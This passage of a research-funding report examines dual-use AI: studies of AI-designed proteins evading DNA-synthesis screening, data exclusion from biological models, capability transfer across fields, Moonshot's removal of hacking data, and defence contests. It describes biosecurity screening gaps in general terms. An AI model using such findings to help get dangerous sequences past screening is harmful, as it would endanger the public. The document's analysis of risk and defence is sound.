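Three studies have tested how well civilian design software works for harmful purposes. They differ in whether anyone made the molecules, which greatly affects what they show.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues asked whether a model for finding medicines could propose toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, concludes that the study showed how easily people could redirect such a model, but did not show that the new molecules were poisonous. The study also concerned small molecules, which are much simpler than proteins.

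The second study is about how DNA suppliers screen orders. Researchers who want to make a designed protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. Many suppliers check who the customer is and use software to look for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues tested whether this software would catch versions of dangerous proteins designed with open-source tools, and found that it did not reliably detect them.

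They then spent ten months working with suppliers and screening companies to fix the problem. The updates greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, according to The Paraphrase Project, the study's web page. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that about 3 per cent of potentially dangerous sequences still got through. The team published its results in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had received the update.

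According to The Tech (2025), the work grew out of an October 2023 safety meeting at the Institute for Protein Design, for which Horvitz and Wittmann had worked with Baker. The people building the design tools therefore helped to find the weakness. The defence was a software update, which could reach suppliers around the world about as quickly as a security update in computing. Biological defences usually take longer, as the vaccine example shows.

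The Wittmann study's main limitation is that it was done entirely on computers. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University accepts that the risk is serious but points out that many of the proteins might be impossible or too difficult to make in useful amounts. Turning a sequence into a working toxin takes "expertise, equipment, time and money".

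The third study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), tested in the laboratory whether redesigned proteins would still work, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The tools could produce proteins with predicted shapes similar to the originals, but these did not necessarily remain active. The researchers concluded that current tools could not reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped detection. Checking the designs also took considerable time, skill and money.

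This result makes the earlier finding less alarming, because a toxin that evades screening is no threat if it doesn't work. But the question remains open, because dangerous proteins may be easier or harder to rewrite than the stand-ins, and the tools have continued to improve. "Not reliably" also means that rewriting could occasionally succeed. Ikonomova and colleagues offer their proteins as a benchmark so that others can test whether the result still holds.

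None of the three studies measured σ. They tested whether harmful use was possible, but not how much progress towards it comes with each unit of progress in medicine. The Urbina study suggests that σ can be high when a design only has to score well on a computer. The Ikonomova result suggests that σ is lower when the product has to work, at least for someone without a good laboratory. A drug company can make a thousand designs, test them all and keep the best. A small group working in secret would find that much harder, although a state weapons programme might not.

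### Why a design is not yet a weapon

Biological engineers work in a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. The National Academies judge that AI design tools help most at the design stage, and that physical production remains a bottleneck however good the models become. Vaccine researchers told the Academies' committee that AI had sped up their designs, but that they still had to test large numbers of them. Laboratory work therefore slows defenders as well as attackers, though defenders can do it openly, with trained staff and public money.

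The second barrier is missing data. A protein's shape is a single measurable property, and for decades thousands of scientists measured shapes and sent the results to one archive. The severity of a virus in people depends on many of its parts at once, on the person it infects and on conditions that change over time. The National Academies give the example of a database with more than 15 million genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus. Researchers have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) also describes data on biological function as an obstacle, in contrast to the successful collection of data on sequences and structures.

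The committee applied this reasoning to three kinds of harm. It found that AI tools could already redesign toxins, but that the damage would probably be local because toxins do not spread from person to person. It thought that models might help make an existing virus or bacterium more harmful by predicting some very specific features, but that they lacked the data to do much more. It found no tool that could design a new virus and no dataset that could train such a tool.

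Newer results have weakened the last of these judgements. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in *Science* that AI models had written complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that 16 of the nearly 300 designs worked. Some killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the researchers based the designs on. The team hopes to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

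The result does not show that AI can design a virus that would cause a pandemic. The viruses can't infect people, they are among the simplest known, and the models had a natural one as a template. The models had also been trained on the genomes of more than 2 million viruses of the same general kind, so the result fits the view that a model's capability depends on its training data. The researchers could safely build and test hundreds of designs, which they could not have done with a virus that causes human disease. Still, the committee had expected that a model would need data on how sequences relate to behaviour. These models got surprisingly far with sequences alone, so the lack of such data may be a weaker barrier than it seemed in 2025.

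Laboratory work could also become less of a barrier. The National Academies expected automated laboratories to make designs easier to build and test, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes laboratories that already run experiments with little or no human help. The National Academies' study left out general chatbots, which may help less skilled people with practical problems, so its reassurance about laboratory skill applies only to specialist design tools.

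### Keeping dangerous data out of models

If a biological model's capabilities depend on its training data, its developers can make it safer by leaving some data out. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, excluded viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models used to design the bacterial viruses, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Leaving data out matters especially for Evo 2 because, as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) explains, its developers released the trained model, code and data for anyone to use, so they can't withdraw access later or check what users ask for.

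*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models performed worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Exclusion has been only partly effective, because further training can restore some of the missing ability. Experts do not yet know how much or how easily.

These exclusions also provide some of the most direct evidence on how well knowledge transfers between areas of the life sciences. Evo 2 trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, yet performed poorly on viruses that infect humans. If general biological knowledge transferred easily, leaving out one group of viruses would have made little difference. By contrast, leaving people out of the PASS image dataset barely affected how well vision networks estimated posture. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the vision networks later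 trained on examples of people. But they suggest that the choice of training data affects a biological model more than an image model, at least until someone trains the model on the missing data.

Bloomfield and colleagues want to extend this approach from models to data, and propose five levels of control for data about viruses. The lowest level imposes no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data, while the highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure facility and take away only checked results. The rules would apply mainly to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this general kind after a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had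 agreed on rules for early genetic engineering.

The National Academies are more sceptical of restrictions. Nobody can easily tell which examples in a dataset give a model a particular ability, so a developer may have to leave out a lot of data to be safe. Data that could help someone make a virus more harmful may also help a doctor check that a virus used in gene therapy is safe. Their committee concluded that restricting large amounts of data would probably hold back research and would be impractical. It recommended that US agencies fund more public data for AI, while weighing the risks.

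The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only a narrow part of the data. They also concede that their levels are preliminary and would need revision if models could learn dangerous abilities from sequences alone. The bacterial viruses make that concern more plausible.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls for any virus causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but they are often least sure what they are facing in the first few weeks.

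So far, US rules concentrate on the laboratory and the DNA supplier. The Congressional Research Service reports that a White House policy from July 2026 on dangerous biological research does not cover most purely computational work. Another, from 5 November, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen their orders and customers. A private foundation could put the same condition in its grants at little cost. A determined criminal could still look for a less careful supplier, so some researchers and companies have asked Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone.

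### Choosing between biological applications

A funder could describe antibody design, enzyme design and the prediction of virus properties as medical or industrial research on proteins, but the three create very different data. The table applies the levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

| | Antibody design | Enzyme design | Virus-property prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data created | Which antibodies attach to a target, and how strongly | Which proteins speed up a reaction, and in what conditions | Which versions of a virus spread, cause disease or escape immunity |
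| Proposed controls | None for most targets, but up to the highest level for some viruses | None for ordinary industrial enzymes | Middle to highest levels |
| Protection against outbreaks | Treatments and tests | Little | Early warning and better vaccines |
| Main route to harm | Reuse of a model or of data on viruses | Better general design tools | The data itself |

The risk of antibody research depends more on the target than on the name of the field. Work on an antibody against a cancer protein produces data about human cells, while work on one against a pandemic virus produces data about the virus. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) points out that the same model that designs antibodies against flu could also help someone study how a virus might attach more strongly to human cells. But antibodies against viruses offer the most direct protection, so a funder who avoided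 them entirely would give up some of the best defensive work. It makes more sense to fund this research and control the sensitive data.

Enzyme design looks safest because a dataset on enzymes that work in cold washing water contains almost no information about how diseases spread, but its methods carry a risk. Ikonomova and colleagues found that redesigned proteins often kept their predicted shape without reliably keeping their activity. Enzyme designers need to solve the same problem, and if a large enzyme project solves it with a general tool, the tool may work on toxins too. The harm would probably still be local, and screening would still be an obstacle. However, better detergent, like crop monitoring, does not protect people from a dangerous technology.

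Predicting the properties of viruses is the hardest case, because doctors and attackers would want the same information. A model that predicts which new variants escape immunity could help manufacturers update a vaccine in time. The data that made such a model possible would also remove one of the barriers to misuse that the National Academies identified.

The earlier model of a defender's lead shows why this matters. Suppose the protective use advances by 1 unit a year, while the harmful use advances by only 0.2 because the necessary data do not exist. A new public dataset then adds 1 unit to the protective use and 0.5 to the harmful one. The protective use arrives a year sooner, but the harmful use arrives two and a half years sooner, so the defenders' lead shrinks by a year and a half. If secure access reduced the harmful gain to 0.1 units, the harmful use would arrive only six months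 sooner, and the defenders' lead would grow by six months. Though the numbers are invented, this example illustrates how the same research could be dangerous or helpful depending on who can use the data.

Funders may also have more influence over data in biology than in most of AI. A company can collect street photographs cheaply, but measuring how thousands of virus variants behave takes specialist laboratories and years of work. If a public funder declines to pay for such a dataset, or pays for it under strict controls, there may be no quick substitute. A state weapons programme could still create its own without the funder being able to find out.

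The National Academies recommend an "if-then" approach that a funder could use before awarding a grant. If researchers collect a certain dataset, then someone should watch for a certain ability in models trained on it. For a virus project, the funder could have independent specialists measure what a model can do with a small sample of the data, inside a secure facility, before paying for the rest. If the sample made the model better at choosing vaccine targets but only slightly better at predicting which changes make a virus more dangerous, the project could go ahead with moderate controls. If both abilities improved, the funder could keep the full dataset in the facility or spend the money on vaccine manufacturing instead.

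## Whether AI capabilities in different fields rise together

Developers of biological models can leave out data on dangerous viruses and still train on the rest of biology. Fields are harder to separate in a general-purpose model, which covers many of them. Suppose a farming charity pays for training that makes such a model better at diagnosing crop disease. If the training improves the model's general reasoning, the model may also get better at finding security flaws in software, and the transfer rate, σ, could be close to 1. If the training only teaches it what leaf rust looks like, σ could be close to zero.

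In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve everything at once. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. A funder has much more room to steer in the contingent world, though benchmark scores would look almost the same in both.

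### Reducing many scores to a few

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that are best at mathematics are also best at programming and science, much of the table is redundant, and one overall score per model can replace many columns. Principal component analysis calculates that score as a weighted sum of the model's benchmark results, using the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining differences as possible.

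In the simplest case, n benchmarks have the same spread of scores and every pair has the same correlation, r. The first component then explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With 20 unrelated benchmarks, r is 0 and the share is 5 per cent. If r is 0.5, the share rises to about 53 per cent.

Epoch AI's real table looks more like the second case, because its first component explained about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in that component, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the rest. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for benchmarks in different ones (0.68).

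The second component was much weaker, barely larger than random data would produce. It separated models good at office work and operating a computer from models good at video questions and very hard mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI suspects this reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents, which carry out programming tasks by themselves.

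If so, the second component shows how steering by application affects the scores. This is discouraging for a charity, because a company with billions of dollars favoured one kind of work across several versions of its model and changed the overall pattern by an amount that is hard to tell from noise.

The analysis has two weaknesses. Few models take every test, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models, which probably made the results look more uniform than they are. The result also depends on which tests and models are included. The *ADELE technical blog* compares two 2023 studies of language models' scores, one that found three separate factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It argues that this kind of analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Exams and programming tasks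 can't show whether recognising tanks in aerial images is a separate ability.

Some methods assume a single ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places every model and benchmark on one numerical scale, which helps researchers follow overall progress when old tests become too easy. A funder can't use the scale to determine whether progress in one field caused progress in another.

### Why scores can rise together without helping one another

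Among children aged two to twelve, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. A principal component analysis of the two would find one strong factor, but teaching children new words does not make them taller.

Computing power has a similar role in AI. A developer that trains a model with ten times the computing power usually also collects more data in every field and hires more people to improve the training. Scores in law, chemistry and hacking then all rise, even if nothing the model learns about law helps it with chemistry. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when a benchmark's data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing models of the same age and training budget would remove some of this effect, but not all of it, since a well-run company may do many unrelated things well.

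Safety researchers ran into the same problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general capability score for dozens of language models and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results, including those on a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress in safety. Other measures, such as some tests of social bias, were largely independent of capability. The more capable models scored higher on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers.

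Epoch AI later found a dominant general factor in a newer and larger set of benchmarks, so the problem remains. Governments now also test dangerous abilities directly. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a benchmark that divides building a cyberattack into milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, beating the model that was most capable at cyberattacks in June 2026 among those anyone can download. The lesson of *Safetywashing* also applies to civilian labels. A grant to raise scores on a medical exam may mostly pay for general capability if those scores rise along with scores in other fields.

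### Different levels, similar growth

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares fields by how long their tasks take people. A model's time horizon, h, is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 100 minutes and β at 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software tasks, a model would succeed at 35 per cent of 200-minute tasks and 23 per cent of 400-minute tasks.

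METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for Tesla's driving software.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
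| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the first group but was improving about as fast. This is expected in the deep world, but also in a contingent world where developers invest in both. Driving improved much more slowly. In the 20 months Tesla's software takes to improve twofold, a field that doubles every four months improves 32-fold. Tesla trains its own driving software, so progress in chatbots does not automatically improve how its cars drive.

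METR found no field in which AI models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, was clearly growing more slowly than exponentially. But most of its benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for, and they barely cover nursing or management. METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for video questions because questions about longer videos were not much harder for the models.

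The time horizons are less certain than their growth rates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's main set of tasks, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is still small compared with a gap of 40 to 100 times.

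However, some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 software tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of computer use, its time horizon may have grown fast in 2025 partly because models were moving through a similarly easy range.

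METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at programming. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

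A plausible cause of the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. This is easy to set up when a computer can check the answer, as in programming, but hard when it takes months to tell whether an answer is good. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

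This gives funders some influence even over general-purpose models. IFP's proposal to unlock scientific datasets relies on progress being uneven in this way. A funder could also pay for an automatic check, such as a large set of crop photographs with laboratory diagnoses, which would let developers train models on a task they had neglected. Whether the benefit is limited to crops depends on how the training affects the model's other capabilities.

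### What practice in one field does for others

Training experiments can test whether capabilities rise together more directly than correlations can, because researchers can change one ingredient and keep the rest the same. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared small language models trained with and without computer code in their data. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. Programming performance rose as much as twelvefold, partly because models trained on almost no code could hardly write any. The code therefore helped in other fields, but much less than in programming itself.

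Training a model in mathematics does not always improve it in other fields. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their other abilities, while copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields.

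So a funder who picks mathematics because it seems harmless could get low or high transfer from the same problems, depending on how the grantee trains the model. Developers have been moving towards reinforcement learning, the method that transfers more. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot gave its newest model much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task at once. An earlier Moonshot paper, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training on text and images together so that each would improve the other. If developers are deliberately seeking transfer between fields, older experiments may understate how much occurs.

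### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published a rare comparison of a large model trained with and without data from a dangerous field. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but the security tasks weaken that claim somewhat.

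Because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, along with Moonshot's figure for an open model from its rival DeepSeek.

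| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material that Moonshot had identified as hacking data lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than K3. Most of the improvement at hacking therefore came without that material. This isn't very surprising, because programming and hacking both mostly require the ability to read unfamiliar code, guess where it will fail and test the guess.

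The test was probably very small. The four scores correspond to 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, so Moonshot seems to have used 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be luck. Its ten-task gain over K3 is much harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that general training raised hacking ability, but it is too weak to show how much the removal reduced it.

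Moonshot also cut the hacking material late, since Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which had already learned from a huge amount of text. Further training doesn't reliably erase what a model already knows, so a developer that excluded hacking material from the start might see a larger drop. On the other hand, anyone who downloads the model can train it on hacking material again, and the test doesn't measure how quickly the lost ability would return.

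We can't estimate σ from these figures either. On Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, the score rose from about 56 per cent for K3 to 61.2 per cent for K3.1 Pro. Dividing the 48-point gain in hacking by the 5-point gain in programming gives a σ of about 9, but that number is unreliable. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large rise in capability, or the reverse. A useful estimate would convert both gains into months of ordinary progress. It would also need programming scores for the version trained without the removal, to show what legitimate users lost because of the removal.

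Hacking is also unusually hard to separate from civilian work. Protein models did much worse on viruses that their developers had left out of the training data, and a general-purpose model may be similarly weak on toxins if it was trained without laboratory results on them. We can't infer from one test on software flaws how much work on crop diagnosis would help with viruses or toxins.

### When a funder buys a narrow ability

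A model built for one job limits transfer more reliably than a filtered general model. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human and could do nothing else. The finished program was useless for hacking, although other researchers could reuse its method. Similarly, someone could copy the design of a crop model trained from scratch on coarse satellite images, but would need new data and more computing power to train it for another use.

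Companies can also combine narrow and general models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes a system in which a Microsoft security model handles 90 per cent of routine scanning for software flaws and passes the hardest 10 per cent to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. A funder who pays for such a system gets a narrow tool, but its best results still depend on a general model.

Grants within the same agricultural programme could affect AI capabilities differently, depending on which part of the system they improve. Labelled photographs of diseased leaves mostly teach a model about leaves, whether the model is narrow or general. Paying a company for access to an existing model adds no ability directly, but it increases the company's revenue. Funding an agent that plans field trials, writes its own analysis software and corrects its mistakes is much closer to general capability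 research, because planning, programming and self-correction are useful in almost every field.

A funder who pays for a narrow model risks funding progress that would have happened anyway. A charity might spend three years on a crop model and then find that the next general-purpose model, paid for by a large company, does the job as well. A narrow model is a better investment when it needs data that companies don't have, must run on a cheap device in a field, or must be more reliable than general models are.

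A funder who is unsure about a dataset could test it on an open model before releasing it. Researchers would train one copy of the model on the new data and another on the same amount of unrelated material, using the same method, then test both on the civilian task and a set of harmful tasks. The test would have to be much larger than Moonshot's appears to have been. Researchers would need about 1,600 harmful tasks for each copy, or fewer if both copies attempted the same ones, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 55 per cent.

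## What funders have tried and what they can show for it

A foundation that wants to steer AI through civilian applications has far less money than the companies it hopes to influence. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta put roughly $400 billion into capital spending, much of it for AI data centres. Most of that buys equipment rather than research, but older figures for AI alone also show heavy company spending. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports that US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, and the European Union $1.2 billion. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019.

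Companies also recruited nearly 70 per cent of AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. By 2022 companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model on 90 per cent of the 20 benchmarks that Brookings examined.

Charitable money is much scarcer, with one exception. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and protection against AI's risks, but most of that money depends on the value of its large stake in OpenAI, which builds general-purpose models. By comparison, IFP estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year.

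A $10 million grant would increase that $100 million by a tenth, but it would add less than 1 per cent to what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. A funder therefore has more influence in a neglected field. It also has more influence when it pays for something that many groups share, such as the Protein Data Bank. Funders could also offer computing time. Canada's national computing platform could recently meet only 20 per cent of academic demand for graphics processors. A funder who offered processors for crop research would get plenty of applications, but some applicants would claim an interest in crops only to get the processors.

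### What "AI for good" funders asked for

Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Funding AI for Good*, studied how civilian funders describe what they want. They searched the web as an applicant might and selected 35 documents from 23 funders, including companies, foundations and government agencies. The 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements date from 2017 to 2025 and represent about $410 million.

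Many of these funders wanted to quickly put a new AI system into use or expand an existing one. Projects lasted from three months to five years, with a median of a year and a half. Google's AI Impact Challenge judged applicants on impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability, so a good solution that needed no AI did not qualify. Few funders offered money to keep a system running after the project ended.

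Earlier research that Lin and colleagues review found little evidence that such projects helped the communities they were meant for, and found that many produced a publication but no working system. Lin and colleagues did not track the results of the 35 programmes, so they can't say whether these did better. Their sample also includes only English documents that turned up in a search.

The funders rarely considered that the AI they funded might be put to military use. In the examples that Lin and colleagues quote, the risks they raised were biased data, privacy and AI's carbon footprint. Yet UNICEF, the UN children's agency, invited start-ups to apply deep learning to satellite images to map schools, health centres, roads and mobile phone towers. Aid agencies could use such maps to respond to an earthquake, but an army could also use them to plan an invasion.

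Whether a call asks for new methods probably matters more for transfer to other fields than the cause it names. Climate Change AI, a non-profit, told applicants that they could use a published algorithm instead of inventing one. Such a grant mostly pays for applying known methods to a climate problem, while a grant that rewards novelty and scale is more likely to produce a technique that people in other fields will use.

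The money seems to change what charities do. In earlier interviews, staff at community organisations told Lin and other researchers that funders' agendas had influenced their projects' goals and the solutions they tried. Other studies found that charities sometimes took up data projects at the expense of their original missions. This is some evidence that funders can steer charities' projects, but it doesn't show that funding those projects draws anyone away from weapons research.

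Funders can also misjudge who will respond. The Wellcome Trust offered a prize for mental health data projects in the United Kingdom and South Africa, and fewer South Africans applied than it had expected. Counting applicants is a modest form of evaluation, but it led Wellcome to hold feedback sessions, give an African research centre the main role in running the next round, and allow more time for projects.

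### Basic research with a battlefield in view

The US Department of Defense is more open about steering, and it has more money. It requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024 alone, over four times the total in Lin and colleagues' nine-year sample. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman collected 7,187 documents from the department's calls for proposals between 2007 and 2023. They used search tools to find relevant calls, then read a selection closely to see how officials described "basic" research, which is supposedly done without a particular use in mind.

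The department often had a use in mind anyway. Its Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship is for "blue sky" research without specific products in mind, but the department also wants work related to long-term national security needs. When the Army called for research on lidar, the laser sensor used in robotaxis, it mentioned that the technology could support "field artillery targeting".

Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a method's progress, name a shortcoming that matters in war, and ask researchers to fix it. In some calls from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls ruled it out. By 2020, a call on machine learning was citing the success of self-driving cars on American roads as a sign of the technology's promise. Civilian work had helped persuade a military funder that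 a method was worth funding, and patent citations would not record this kind of transfer.

Universities apply the labels just as loosely. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department, classed a tactical vehicle named Crusher as non-weapons research because the university itself had not put weapons on it.

Widder and colleagues are openly critical of military funding and chose documents to illustrate an argument, so their examples don't show how common such wording is. They also had no data on who won the grants or what the research produced, so they can't show how many weapons came out of it. A mathematician may add a sentence about the battlefield to a proposal and then carry on as before, as some medical researchers seem to do after winning targeted grants. The study is still good evidence that the label "basic" is a poor guide to a funder's aims.

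### A contest to repair software

Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA, which organised the desert races for driverless vehicles, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest meant to favour defenders. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA chose programs that hospitals, power plants and water systems rely on, and ran the contest with the government's health research agency (DARPA, 2025). The prizes came to $29.5 million (DARPA, 2024). Axios reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the contestants more than $1 million in credits for their models, so the teams built partly on general-purpose AI that others had paid for.

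The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs. This let them calculate what share the systems missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 of 70 |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 | 43 |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found by accident | 1 | 18 |

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, repairs took 45 minutes on average and each successful task cost about $152 in computing, according to the agency's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA then offered finalists another $1.4 million for fixing important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

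DARPA could reward repair, but it could not separate repair from attack, because both start with finding a flaw and proving that it is real. The systems were better at finding flaws than at fixing them in both rounds. The gap narrowed in the second round, although the comparison is rough because the two rounds used different flaws. Six of the 18 real flaws were in programs written in C, the main language of the Linux kernel. The systems repaired none of those six, but they did repair 11 of the flaws in Java programs, according to CyberScoop.

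Finalists also had to release their systems as open source, which DARPA expected would speed up their use. Open release helps volunteers who maintain free programs and could never afford a security team, but it equally helps criminals, who need to find only one unpatched flaw.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the contest, because there was no comparison group. One clue is that, according to the DARPA results, a program's own maintainers found and patched one of the six C flaws at about the same time. General-purpose models have also improved very quickly at hacking, as Moonshot's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, so companies would probably have developed much of the ability to find flaws anyway. The contest may have made more difference to automatic repair, and to maintainers' willingness to accept repairs from a machine. *SoK* (2026), a research paper on the contest,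 analyses why some systems scored better than others, which will help whoever organises the next one, but it does not settle how much the contest itself added.

### Programmes at an earlier stage

IFP's Launch Sequence is a collection of project proposals, and in the foreword IFP asks for people to build them. Its theory relies on path dependence and uneven progress in AI. Proving mathematically that all critical software is secure would be very expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it cheap. IFP would rather fund ways to notice when that happens and prepare government agencies to buy the results than start the proofs too early. This is sensible advice on additionality. IFP also says that American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, by which time a company may have overtaken the proposal.

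IFP also thinks that differential technology development, as first proposed, gives too little weight to ordinary benefits. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, such as better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A funder can support AI for those vaccines without a theory about which inventions should come first. Such a grant would be worthwhile even if it drew nobody away from dangerous work, as long as any harmful uses it brought closer were minor.

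Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. The programme steers research by method as well as by application. Researchers write a mathematical description of a system, such as an electricity grid, and the limits it must stay within. An AI must then prove that its plan respects those limits. The description of the grid would be of little use to an army, but the tools for checking proofs could also work on missile software. The transfer rate is therefore low for the programme's data but possibly high for its tools, as with Coefficient Giving's protein grants, which paid for both a flu vaccine and general design software.

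### Civilian-only money

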